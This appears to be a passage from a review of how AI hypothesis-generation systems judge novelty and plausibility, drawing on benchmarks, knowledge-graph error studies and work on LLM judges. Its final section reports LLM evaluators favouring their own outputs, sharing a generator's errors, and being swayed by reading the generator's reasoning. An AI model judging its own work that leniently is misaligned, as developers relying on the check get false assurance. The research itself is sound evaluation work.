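| Always answer 3 | 31.4% | 0.86 | 9.6% | none |
| Random grade | 20% | 1.44 | about 18.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 0.93 | 17.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium reasoning | 31.8% | 0.92 | 23.4% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning | 33.6% | 0.88 | 21.1% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 32.1% | 0.87 | 18.7% | 0.21 |

GPT-5.6 Terra graded only six more of the 277 test ideas correctly than it would have by always answering 3. The newer models' grades had correlations of about 0.2 with the reviewers' grades, so the models pick up some of what the reviewers saw, but not much. No RINoBench scores have appeared for the GPT-6 models.

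The seven models that Schopf and Färber tested mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any idea as "not novel", which is the main purpose of a novelty check. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found that six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, also gave mostly middle grades. Only Gemini 3 Pro occasionally used the lowest and highest grades.

The models' explanations were much better than their grades. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the known elements that reviewers pointed out and 86% of the new ones, and fewer than 1% of its arguments lacked support in the idea or the papers. These figures are less certain than those for the grades because language models merged the reviewers' comments and scored the comparison. Still, they suggest that an evaluator's list of overlaps with earlier papers is more useful than its novelty score.

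Schopf and colleagues tried to get better grades by training a small classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, taken at the end of its reasoning. The best average F-score rose to 25.2%, which is still low, and the method works only on models whose internals are open to researchers.

RINoBench may understate the models' ability because the reviewers scored "novelty and significance" together, so a model that judged novelty alone could disagree with them and still be right. In another respect, the benchmark is too easy. Its related papers come from the submission's citations, and Schopf and Färber removed ideas when the reviewers' arguments depended on a paper missing from that list. This excluded many cases in which the submission did not cite the closest earlier work.

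### How much does the Idea Novelty Checker improve?

Shahid and colleagues tried to improve the verdict by showing GPT-4o 15 ideas that experts had labelled, along with the experts' reasons. The model then agreed with the experts on 81% of 32 test ideas, for a kappa of 0.59. With AI Researcher's instructions and the same ten papers per idea, the same model reached 78% and a kappa of 0.52. Shahid and colleagues describe this as about 13% higher agreement, but their method matched the experts on only one more idea, 26 instead of 25. The same experts had also labelled both the examples and the test ideas, which favours their method.

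The ranking step seems to matter more. Shahid and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on 58 ideas that were already known, most of them from published papers, and it recognised 52. When they ranked papers by general relevance instead of by facet, it recognised eight, and with keyword search alone it recognised three.

That drop is surprisingly large, given that the two ranking methods shared about eight of their ten papers on average. Perhaps the decisive paper was usually one of the other two. The test included no new ideas, so it cannot show whether the complete system wrongly rejects them.

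### Does this apply to biomedicine?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine learning. The main exception is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They gave language models the research questions from recent preprints, 88% of them in biology or medicine, and had the models propose hypotheses. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings.

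Bao and colleagues then had three models rate the same hypotheses. One of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, searches the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty or any other quality. When asked which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel, o4-mini Deep Research was right 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because it gave nearly all the hypotheses similar, fairly high ratings.

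Bao and colleagues trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings, and 69% of the time it picked the biology hypothesis that scientists considered more novel. The scientists did not have to search for earlier papers, and they gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own work. The study therefore tests how well models predict biologists' impressions of novelty, not how often they label a published biomedical finding as new.

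The search problem very likely carries over to biomedical loops, because a model can't compare a hypothesis with a paper it is never given, and many biomedical papers are not free to read. A judge that rarely labels ideas "not novel" would do the same harm there.

Rewording may be less of a problem for the names of drugs, genes and diseases, because standard vocabularies list their synonyms. No such list would connect a "resonance graph" to a "weighted adjacency matrix", and biomedicine has no standard vocabulary for describing mechanisms either, so a reworded mechanism could still pass as new. A biomedical claim such as "cadmium worsens diabetic retinopathy" also has fewer parts than a machine-learning method, so it should be easier to recognise once the search has found the right paper.

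Biomedicine needs its own rules for which differences from earlier work make an idea new. A result in mice may leave the same claim about patients untested, and a drug that works in one disease may be a new idea in another. The judge in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) counts a method as new if nobody has used it in the biomedical field in question, even if it is common elsewhere. That is reasonable for a system that looks for methods to borrow, but "novel" then means something different than it does in a system that looks for unpublished findings.

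An idea's novelty score also depends on which papers the judge compares it with. When Wang and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in four open models from 2026, the average novelty of the models' machine-learning ideas rose from 3.16 to 3.37 out of 5, judged against the papers the models had read. In a smaller test on two topics, judged against papers from a web search, it went from 2.29 to 2.21. BioDisco's Critic makes the first kind of comparison when it checks whether an idea is absent from the background summary, so its novelty score could rise in the same way.

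Wang and colleagues instruct the web-search judge to report whether its search covered the relevant literature well, and to cap its confidence at 2 out of 5 if coverage was low. A biomedical system could copy this safeguard, which would let users tell whether a search that found nothing was thorough.

Developers had released code for 20 of the 24 runnable research agents in Ding and colleagues' August 2026 survey, but they reported a method for verifying novelty for only nine (38%). Even a reported check can miss earlier work. AI Scientist searches the literature before it accepts an idea, yet Gupta and Pruthi's experts found confirmed sources for three of its ten papers.

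## What does a plausibility score measure?

The evaluator also has to judge whether a hypothesis is plausible, and most systems reduce that judgment to a score. The score can be high because the text is fluent and sounds expert, because the conclusion agrees with the graph, because published evidence supports the reasoning, or because the hypothesis is true. Users want the score to track truth, but an evaluator that reads only texts can't directly check whether a hypothesis is true. The evidence behind a score can also be thin. BioVerge's evaluator gave the heavy-metals hypothesis 75 out of 100, although its searches supported only one step of the argument.

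Three worked examples from *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026), a benchmark for biomedical hypothesis generation, show that a hypothesis can easily have one of these qualities without another. All three concern primary hyperoxaluria type 1, an inherited disease in which the body makes too much oxalate, and are scored on a scale from 5 to 25. The textbook explanation, mutations in the gene AGXT, scores 14. A second hypothesis, that a lack of the enzyme CDO1 makes the disease worse by turning surplus cysteine into more oxalate, scores 15, even though it is described as overconfident in the accompanying notes. A more careful version of the CDO1 hypothesis scores 25, with a note that the score does not imply experimental confirmation.

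The established fact gets the lowest total because the rubric also gives points for novelty and a clear experiment. That makes sense for choosing what to test next, but the total doesn't measure how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

### Two endpoints or a full path

Okonkwo and colleagues wanted to know whether models reason from a path in a graph or just write a convincing story about the two entities at its ends. They merged three curated databases of human biochemistry (KEGG, Rhea and UniProt) into a graph of 17,449 nodes and 31,709 edges. They selected 550 paths from it, each linking an enzyme-related entity to a rare disease. For 520 of them, a PubMed search found no article that mentioned both entities.

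Six models each wrote one hypothesis per path under four conditions, which makes 13,200 hypotheses:

1. Source only: the model saw only the enzyme.
2. Full path, compression: it saw the whole path, and had to build a hypothesis around the most meaningful step.
3. Full path, interpretation: it saw the whole path, and had to discuss which steps were strong or weak before writing the hypothesis.
4. Endpoints only: it saw the enzyme and the disease but nothing in between.

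The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B and two biomedical models, BioMistral-7B and MedGemma-27B. Newer models now outperform all of them. GPT-4o was the main judge, but Qwen3-235B scored GPT-4o's hypotheses so that no model judged its own. The judges scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The fifth, evidence proportionality, measures whether the strength of a claim matches the evidence the generator had.

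| Condition | Relevance | Mechanism | Testability | Novelty | Evidence proportionality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 1.01 | 3.09 | 4.04 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 12.43 |
| Full path, compression | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 15.14 |
| Full path, interpretation | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 14.96 |
| Endpoints only | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 16.68 |

Hypotheses written from the two endpoints alone received the highest total, so a loop that selected for high totals would have favoured them over hypotheses written with the path.

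The instructions explain some of this lead. In the endpoints-only condition, Okonkwo and colleagues told the models to connect the enzyme to the named disease and to state which result would refute the hypothesis. In the interpretation condition, they told the models they didn't have to reach the disease if the path contained a stronger claim. The rubric gives points for reaching the disease and for a test that could refute the hypothesis, so differences in relevance and testability are unsurprising. The 0.80-point lead in novelty is harder to explain this way. A model that isn't given the path can invent a mechanism, and an invented mechanism may well look new.

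The full path clearly won only on evidence proportionality, where the judges saw a small difference, 2.81 against 2.58. Three PhD-level human experts saw a much larger difference when they scored the hypotheses for 55 of the paths on this criterion without being told the conditions. They gave an average of 3.48 to hypotheses from the full path with compression and 2.11 to those from the endpoints alone. On 50 of the 55 paths, all three called the endpoints-only hypothesis speculative.

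The gap was thus 1.37 points for the experts and 0.23 for the judges, but the two figures come from different samples. The judges' averages cover all 550 paths and all six models, and the gap varied a lot between models. GPT-4o's hypotheses scored 0.75 points higher with the full path, while Llama's scored 0.21 points lower. The experts may have read more hypotheses from models with a large gap. Still, even the largest of the six gaps is little more than half of the experts', which suggests that the judges were too lenient towards fluent speculation. A firm comparison would need the judges' averages for the hypotheses that the experts read.

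The criterion, whose full name in the rubric is "Evidence Proportionality and Full-Path Use", also favours the full path by design. The judges were told what input each generator received. The experts were not, but they could probably guess it, because hypotheses generated from the full path often came with an explanation of which steps the model had picked.

Following a path doesn't make a hypothesis true either. Experts who reviewed all 550 paths rejected none of them, but judged only about 40% to be directly supported at every step. Each of the others had at least one doubtful step through a node with many edges, such as congenital lactase deficiency. On longer paths, the models also tended to focus on one strong step and omit either the enzyme or the disease.

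### Scrambling the path

To test whether the models used the order of the steps, Okonkwo and colleagues kept the enzyme and the disease in place and shuffled the nodes between them in the 518 paths that had at least three such nodes. They left the instructions unchanged.

| Score | Condition | Original path | Shuffled path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence proportionality | Compression | 2.81 | 2.01 |
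| Evidence proportionality | Interpretation | 2.73 | 2.13 |
| Novelty | Compression | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| Novelty | Interpretation | 2.65 | 2.76 |

These averages appear to exclude GPT-4o, since they exactly match the averages of the other five models' scores. But GPT-4o's evidence proportionality fell by a similar amount.

The drop in evidence proportionality is good evidence that most of the models used the path, because neither the endpoints nor the instructions had changed. But BioMistral-7B's score in the interpretation condition fell by only 0.02, so it probably never used the order of the steps.

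Novelty scores did not fall significantly in either condition. The judges rated hypotheses built on a scrambled chain of biochemistry just as novel as those built on the real one. This kind of novelty score can't separate a new idea from a muddled one. Adding it to the total, as the HypoKG rubric does, makes it easier for a muddled hypothesis to pass.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

HypoKG's judges scored each hypothesis as a whole. In May 2025, Xiong and colleagues had introduced a more detailed check called KnowHD, together with the TruthHypo benchmark that Ke and colleagues later used to test BioDisco. KnowHD works in three steps:

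1. A language model splits a hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into atomic claims, each of which makes a single statement.
2. For each claim, a program retrieves up to eight passages from PubMed by keyword, as well as every edge in the graph that joins two entities named in the claim.
3. A language model returns 1 if this material supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

The share of claims that get a 1 is the groundedness of the hypothesis. If *C*(*h*) is the set of claims for hypothesis *h*,

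groundedness(*h*) = (1 ÷ |*C*(*h*)|) × Σ 1[context(*p*) ⊨ *p*],

where the sum runs over every claim *p* in *C*(*h*), and the bracketed term is 1 if the retrieved material supports *p* and 0 otherwise. The check can also run on the literature alone or the graph alone.

Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, as it stood in 1986, might split into four claims:

1. People with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood.
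2. Fish oil makes blood less viscous.
3. Viscous blood contributes to the attacks.
4. Fish oil therefore helps people with Raynaud's.

The literature of the time supported the first two. If it supported neither of the others, groundedness would be 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether better-grounded hypotheses are more likely to be true. TruthHypo asks whether two entities have a positive relation, a negative relation, or none. Neither the generator nor KnowHD could search the papers that the correct answers came from. On the 1,209 chemical–gene pairs, GPT-4o-mini with access to the graph and the literature was right 60.96% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 40% of the time. Among the hypotheses with groundedness above 80%, accuracy rose to 72.77%.

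This is evidence that hypotheses with better-supported reasoning are more likely to be true, although more than a quarter of the well-grounded ones were still wrong. Xiong and colleagues found two common kinds of error among these. In one, the model concluded that two entities were unrelated despite evidence that they were related. In the other, it paraphrased the material it had received without reasoning about it. Paraphrase gets high groundedness almost automatically, since every claim comes from the sources.

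That may explain why giving GPT-4o-mini access to the literature raised its groundedness on all three kinds of pair but lowered its accuracy.

| Pair | Groundedness, model alone | Groundedness, with literature | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 74.49% | 83.20% | 61.29% | 59.80% |
| Disease and gene | 78.91% | 85.32% | 59.33% | 53.73% |
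| Gene and gene | 76.16% | 84.48% | 53.02% | 51.19% |

The generator and the checker searched the same articles by the same method, so a generator that stayed close to those articles would inevitably look well grounded. Some of the drops in accuracy are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect from the groundedness scores. Groundedness seems useful for ranking hypotheses from one generator, but much less useful for comparing generators that are given different source material.

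### Choosing with groundedness

Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each question and kept the one with the highest groundedness. With both the graph and the literature available, average accuracy over the three kinds of pair was 63.44%, compared with 59.93% when the model wrote only one hypothesis. This modest gain required generating five times as many hypotheses and checking them. The larger GPT-4o reached 66.95% with only one hypothesis.

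When the model had no outside material, taking the majority answer among several attempts scored 61.86%, while choosing an answer by groundedness scored 59.83%. Majority voting needs no graph or literature search, so any plausibility check should outperform it before a developer adopts the check. All four models in the study date from 2024, and no KnowHD results for a current model have appeared.

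In a human study, Xiong and colleagues used open-ended hypotheses instead of fixed relations. They had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each research background in Qi and colleagues' collection, then paired the most grounded with the least grounded. They kept the 54 pairs with a wide gap in groundedness (83.94% versus 40.61% on average). Two experts chose the hypothesis in each pair that seemed more likely to be true. They picked the better-grounded one 59.26% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 61.11% of the time.

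The reported p-value of 0.027 for the experts is too low. It appears to come from treating 59.26% and 40.74% as results from two separate groups, when they are shares of the same 54 choices. Testing 32 of 54 choices against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 71%. The study therefore does not establish whether experts prefer better-grounded hypotheses. It also measured only the experts' opinion of what was likely to be true, since nobody tested the hypotheses.

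### Supported but not new

If a loop's novelty and plausibility checks look for the same triple in the same graph, no proposal can pass both, because the novelty check rejects any triple found in the graph and the plausibility check supports only those triples. HypoKG shows a milder form of this conflict, in which a textbook hypothesis about AGXT has overwhelming evidence but scores 1 out of 5 for novelty.

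Developers can ease this conflict by applying the novelty check only to the hypothesis's conclusion, which should be absent from the literature, and the plausibility check only to the steps that lead to it, which should be present. In the fish-oil example, claim 4 is the conclusion, so the plausibility check would cover only claims 1 to 3. The literature supported two of those three, so groundedness would be 67% instead of 50%.

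KnowHD mostly does this, because it checks mainly the reasoning. But Xiong and colleagues describe splitting the hypothesis into claims too, so the conclusion may count as one of them. A new conclusion has no support by definition, which would limit a hypothesis with *n* claims to a groundedness of (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. With five claims, the limit would be 80%, so the hypothesis could never exceed an 80% threshold, however good its reasoning.

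Scoring the steps also has a weakness, because every claim counts equally, whether or not the conclusion depends on it. The fish-oil idea depends on claim 3, which lacks support, but a generator could still raise the score by adding facts that nobody disputes. If three of five claims have support, groundedness is 60%, and adding five textbook statements would raise it to 80% without improving the argument. To prevent this, the checker could mark the claims that the conclusion needs and report the weakest of them separately.

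A chain can also fail when every step is correct, for example if fish oil thins the blood too little to matter. KnowHD checks the claims one at a time and does not separately check whether together they support the conclusion.

### A judge that follows its sources

The results are more favourable for SKiM-GPT, the program that scores a hypothesis from −2 to +2 after reading abstracts. Freeman and colleagues ran it ten times on each of their 14 hypotheses and compared its median score with the scores of four biologists, all co-authors, who had read the same abstracts. With irrelevant abstracts filtered out, the program's scores matched the biologists' in all 14 cases on whether the evidence pointed for or against the hypothesis. In 12 cases, its median fell within the range of the biologists' scores.

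Freeman and colleagues also took the 20 strongest statistical links their search had found between breast cancer, a gene and an approved drug. SKiM-GPT classified 19 correctly, confirming 16 real treatments and rejecting three false leads, such as the idea that crizotinib treats breast cancer through the gene EGFR. In the remaining case, the search had confused the gene SLN with "sentinel lymph node", and no relevant abstracts were left to score. These are good results, but most of the links were already known. The test shows that the program can recognise existing evidence, which is easier than judging an untested idea.

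Another experiment tested whether SKiM-GPT relies on the abstracts or on what its underlying model learned in training. Freeman and colleagues fabricated abstracts about 20 drugs approved for breast cancer. Without any abstracts, the program's output strongly supported the claim that the drugs help patients. When the fabricated abstracts reported no relationship, or reported that the drugs did not work, the output supported those claims instead.

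A score that follows the supplied text is useful for measuring support, because the user can trace it to particular papers. But errors in the text can carry over into the score. In the same experiment, SKiM-GPT endorsed false statements about approved medicines because the abstracts contained them. An evaluator that follows a graph will likewise repeat the graph's mistakes.

### Errors in the graph

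Most of those mistakes probably come from the software that reads the papers. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining* describes INDRA, a system that combines statements from several text-mining programs, and attributes the overwhelming majority of incorrect statements to reading errors. The software may mistake one gene for another, turn activation into inhibition, or miss the word "not". It may also read "we tested whether A causes B" as "A causes B", which would give an evaluator false support for that hypothesis.

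The error rate depends heavily on the software and on how strictly people judge its output. In *Re-curation and rational enrichment of knowledge graphs in Biological Expression Language*, curators checked statements that INDRA had assembled about a set of genes, and on average only 35.75% of a gene's statements were correct before editing. *Humans and machines in biomedical knowledge curation* reports that the curators checked 2,989 statements in all, of which they accepted 30.7%, corrected 48.6% and could not fix the other 20.7%. This work dates from 2019 and counted a statement as correct only if every detail was right. *Towards medical knowmetrics* cites precision between 75% and 96% for SemRep, the older program that misread the sentence about losartan and cough.

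The more edges a path has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each edge has an 80% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, a three-edge path has a 51% chance of being correct (0.8³). At 90% per edge, the chance is 73%. An evaluator should therefore open the articles behind all three edges before giving a hypothesis credit for the path.

Correctly extracted findings can also be wrong. *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* points out that text-mining programs generally take published claims at face value. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* examined 51,292 published claims about the effect of a drug on a gene. Of these, 45,624 (89%) rested on a single supporting finding, and 3,154 (6%) had findings both for and against them. In a graph, a disputed claim may appear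 as two edges with opposite labels, and an evaluator that looks only for support will find it for either version. KnowHD has this weakness because it is instructed to check whether the material supports a claim but not whether other material contradicts it. SKiM-GPT handles disagreement better because its scale includes negative scores.

The number of papers behind an edge is a rough guide to its reliability. *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* reports that large-scale experiments in yeast confirmed 8% of the interactions that appeared in the literature fewer than three times, and up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times. Such experiments cannot detect some types of interaction, so the unconfirmed claims may still be true. The difference between rare and frequent claims is more informative, and it gives developers a reason to store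 a count of supporting papers with each edge, so that a single report doesn't count as much as fifty.

Retracted papers are a smaller problem. *The landscape of biomedical research* found 13,569 papers that PubMed had marked as retracted in April 2023, and 18,786 PubMed papers in a separate database of retractions that September. Both counts are tiny compared with the total of more than 37 million abstracts. Even though they were made five months apart, they differ enough that developers should check both sources.

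One retracted paper can still affect several edges. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* reports that curators of Reactome, a database of biological pathways, found 62 retracted papers among its 39,806 references. They reviewed 90 reactions that depended on these papers, revised 66 and removed 18. Reactome's experts select authoritative papers and try to get at least two independent opinions on each reaction. A graph that software builds from every available abstract lacks these safeguards, so a larger share of its edges may be affected.

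### Much-studied entities

Even a graph without errors would contain far more about some entities than about others. In Hetionet, a graph of about 47,000 biomedical entities, breast cancer has 1,159 edges, 540 of which record gene associations. Fallopian tube cancer has 29, three of which record gene associations. Some of this difference is biological, but much of it reflects how many people have studied each disease.

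Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, examined how this affects programs that predict missing edges. These programs learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entity and relation. A common one, TransE, scores a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) as

−‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖,

so the score is highest when adding the relation's numbers to those of the first entity gives a result close to the second entity. Developers use such scores to rank, for example, the genes most likely to be involved in a disease. Bonner and colleagues found that genes with many edges ranked high whatever the disease was. The number of edges seemed to matter more than any biological information in them.

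A node's number of edges is called its degree. To find out how much degree alone can predict, Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, repeatedly rewired networks at random while keeping every node's degree the same. The share of rewired networks in which two nodes are joined is the probability of an edge due to degree alone. For two nodes with degrees *u* and *v* in a network of *m* edges, it is approximately

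*uv* ÷ √[(*uv*)² + (*m* − *u* − *v* + 1)²].

Suppose a network has 12,000 edges between diseases and genes, and one gene has edges to 20 diseases. The formula uses only edge counts, with no information about the biology of the gene or the disease. It gives a 69% chance of an edge between this gene and a disease linked to 540 genes, such as breast cancer, and a 0.5% chance for a disease linked to three genes, such as fallopian tube cancer.

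Zietz and colleagues used this probability to predict the edges of 20 networks from Hetionet. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a real edge gets a higher score than a pair without an edge, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Degree alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 in 17 of the 20 networks. When they hid 30% of the edges and predicted those, it exceeded 0.9 in 14 networks.

When they used a network of protein interactions built partly from the literature to predict a second network produced by systematic laboratory screening, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. Popularity predicted which interactions were in the literature but not which ones the screening would find. Researchers will probably keep publishing mostly about the entities they already study, so a plausibility score that only favours popular entities could still do well in a time-split test.

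Other kinds of network show the same effect. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.83 for degree alone across 90 networks of many types, and applies a correction in which each real edge is compared only with node pairs of similar degree. *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance* proposes a related remedy for biomedical graphs. Adding attribute data about entities to their embeddings can also help. *BioBLP* does this, and it outperformed methods without such data on entities with few edges, which included at least 75% of the diseases in its graph.

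Language models have a similar preference, which they presumably learn from the same literature. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes and found them clearly more accurate on much-studied genes than on little-studied ones. In HypoKG's source-only condition, the models had to choose a disease themselves, and they most often chose fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease or type 2 diabetes, although every path ended in a rare disease. They could hardly have guessed which one, so the low relevance score in that condition is not a fair criticism, but their choices do show which diseases they favor without guidance. The judges still gave these hypotheses 4.04 out of 5 for testability, the highest average of the four conditions.

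LLM judges may also favour some topics. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that language models gave systematically higher scores to published life and health sciences papers on some topics than on others. Two models from different companies, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B, showed some of the same differences, so adding a second judge from another company might not remove them. Without expert scores for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference is bias and how much reflects the quality of the papers.

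None of these studies measured the effect on plausibility scores inside a loop. Developers could measure it by taking hypotheses known to be false, replacing the rare disease in each with a common one for which the claim is also false, and counting how often the score goes up.

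## Why does the evaluator tend to agree with the generator?

An evaluator's approval is evidence that a proposal is true only if the evaluator accepts true proposals at a higher rate than false ones. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 400 are true, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. It accepts 320 true proposals and 180 false ones, so 64% of the accepted proposals are true. If the evaluator instead tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, and so accepts 70% of the false proposals, it accepts 420 false ones along with the same 320 true ones. Only 43% of the accepted proposals are then true.

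In general, if *b* is the share of proposals that are true, and the evaluator passes a share *t* of the true ones and *f* of the false ones, the share of accepted proposals that are true is

*bt* ÷ [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between this share and *b* the verifier gain. It is 24 percentage points for the better evaluator in the example and 3 for the worse one. If *f* equals *t*, the gain is zero and the loop does no better than it would by accepting everything. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of language models, in which one model kept answering a question until the other accepted an answer. The calculated gain predicted the actual improvement well when they allowed up to ten attempts.

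A developer could easily mistake the worse evaluator for the better one. The worse one accepts 74% of the proposals and the better one 50%, so with the worse one the loop finishes sooner and the generator and evaluator seem to work well together. The developer would have to test both evaluators on false hypotheses to find the problem, because both accept 80% of known true findings.

An evaluator can come to share the generator's mistakes by three routes:

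- **Shared weights.** The same model plays both roles. Its weights, the numbers set in training, hold the same knowledge and the same misconceptions in each role.
- **Shared memory.** The evaluator reads the conversation in which the generator arrived at the proposal.
- **Shared evidence.** Both modules look things up in the same graph or the same set of articles.

A system can separate its generator and evaluator in some ways but not others. BioVerge's double agent gives them separate memories, but both run on gpt-4o-mini and search the same database.

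### The same model in both roles

Early work on shared weights looked at self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to rate its own model's output higher than equally good text from other sources. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In each pair of models, the combined preference for their own summaries was greater than could be justified, because two models that each rate their own summaries above the other's can't both be right.

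GPT-4 could also distinguish its own summaries from those written by people or other models with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose and fell with their ability to recognise them. All three models are long out of date. Summaries also have no right answer, so a model that favoured its own may sometimes have been correct.

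Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers out of bias or because those answers are better. They used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For the stronger models, self-preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, its answer was the right one 97% of the time.

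When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge and its own answer was wrong but the other model's was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models were wrong less often than weaker ones, but when they were wrong, they preferred their own answers more often. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

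The second result matters more for a hypothesis loop. Qwen2.5-72B was rarely wrong on these mathematics problems when the competing model was right, so its bias did little harm overall. But a generator of new biomedical hypotheses is probably wrong much of the time, and the evaluator's purpose is to catch those errors.

A model that gets a problem wrong will often make the same error when it checks the answer, whoever wrote it. This could explain the 86% without any preference for familiar text. If so, hiding the author's identity or rewording the proposal would not help, but using an evaluator that makes different errors might.

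### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models make different errors to some extent, but much less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

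Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges of the others. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the bias extends beyond a judge's own output, as all nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

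More recent models show an even stronger overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several groups of models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where *n* is the actual number. The results below are for 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a general test of such judgments.

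| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Each was wrong on about 8% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so when one model is wrong, another has a roughly 60% chance of being wrong too. These models date from 2026 but are no longer the strongest available.

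Mixing in the weaker open-weight models made the errors more independent, but it didn't reliably make the majority vote more accurate. On RewardBench, the mixed group's vote was slightly less accurate than the three strongest models' vote. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, on response safety, the mixed group's vote was more accurate (71.3% compared with 68.0%). A developer choosing an evaluator has to weigh accuracy against independence, and the better choice seems to depend on the task.

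Adding a second evaluator to the earlier example gives an estimate of the effect on a loop. Suppose each evaluator passes 80% of true proposals and 30% of false ones, and the loop accepts only what both pass. If their errors are independent, 83% of the accepted proposals are true. If the second always repeats the first's verdict, 64% are true, the same as with one evaluator. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.56 among true proposals and also among false ones, 70% are true, so the second evaluator provides about a third of the benefit that an independent one would.

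Even so, a different model is usually a better judge than the generator's own model. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when models checked answers from other model families, less when they checked answers from their own family, and least when they checked their own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems also accepted more of their own family's incorrect answers. A separate self-check may add little because newer models already check their work as they go. For example, phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family.

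These experiments used questions with known answers, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic. A judge can check a proof line by line without already having the answer. But checking a claim about cadmium and the retina requires facts the judge may lack, so changing the model will probably help biomedical loops less than it helped in mathematics.

Some of the overlap between judges may come from the task itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", a different kind of judge, and found that their errors were also correlated. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when given more reasoning effort. Shared training is one possible cause, but the judges may also have all read an instruction too literally or lacked a convention that the human raters knew. Disagreement among the raters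 could also have contributed. The data could not separate these explanations, and swapping one model for another would address only some of them.

### Reading the generator's reasoning

Sharing memory with the generator can make an evaluator lenient even if the two run on different models. A language model writes its verdict as a continuation of the text in its context, so if that text contains several paragraphs arguing for a proposal, a verdict that agrees is a natural continuation.

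In BioVerge's run on heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, the evaluator began with "Now that I have proposed a hypothesis" and later referred to "my hypothesis". Its wording did not distinguish its role from the generator's. This fits Yang and colleagues' suspicion that the single agent was overconfident.

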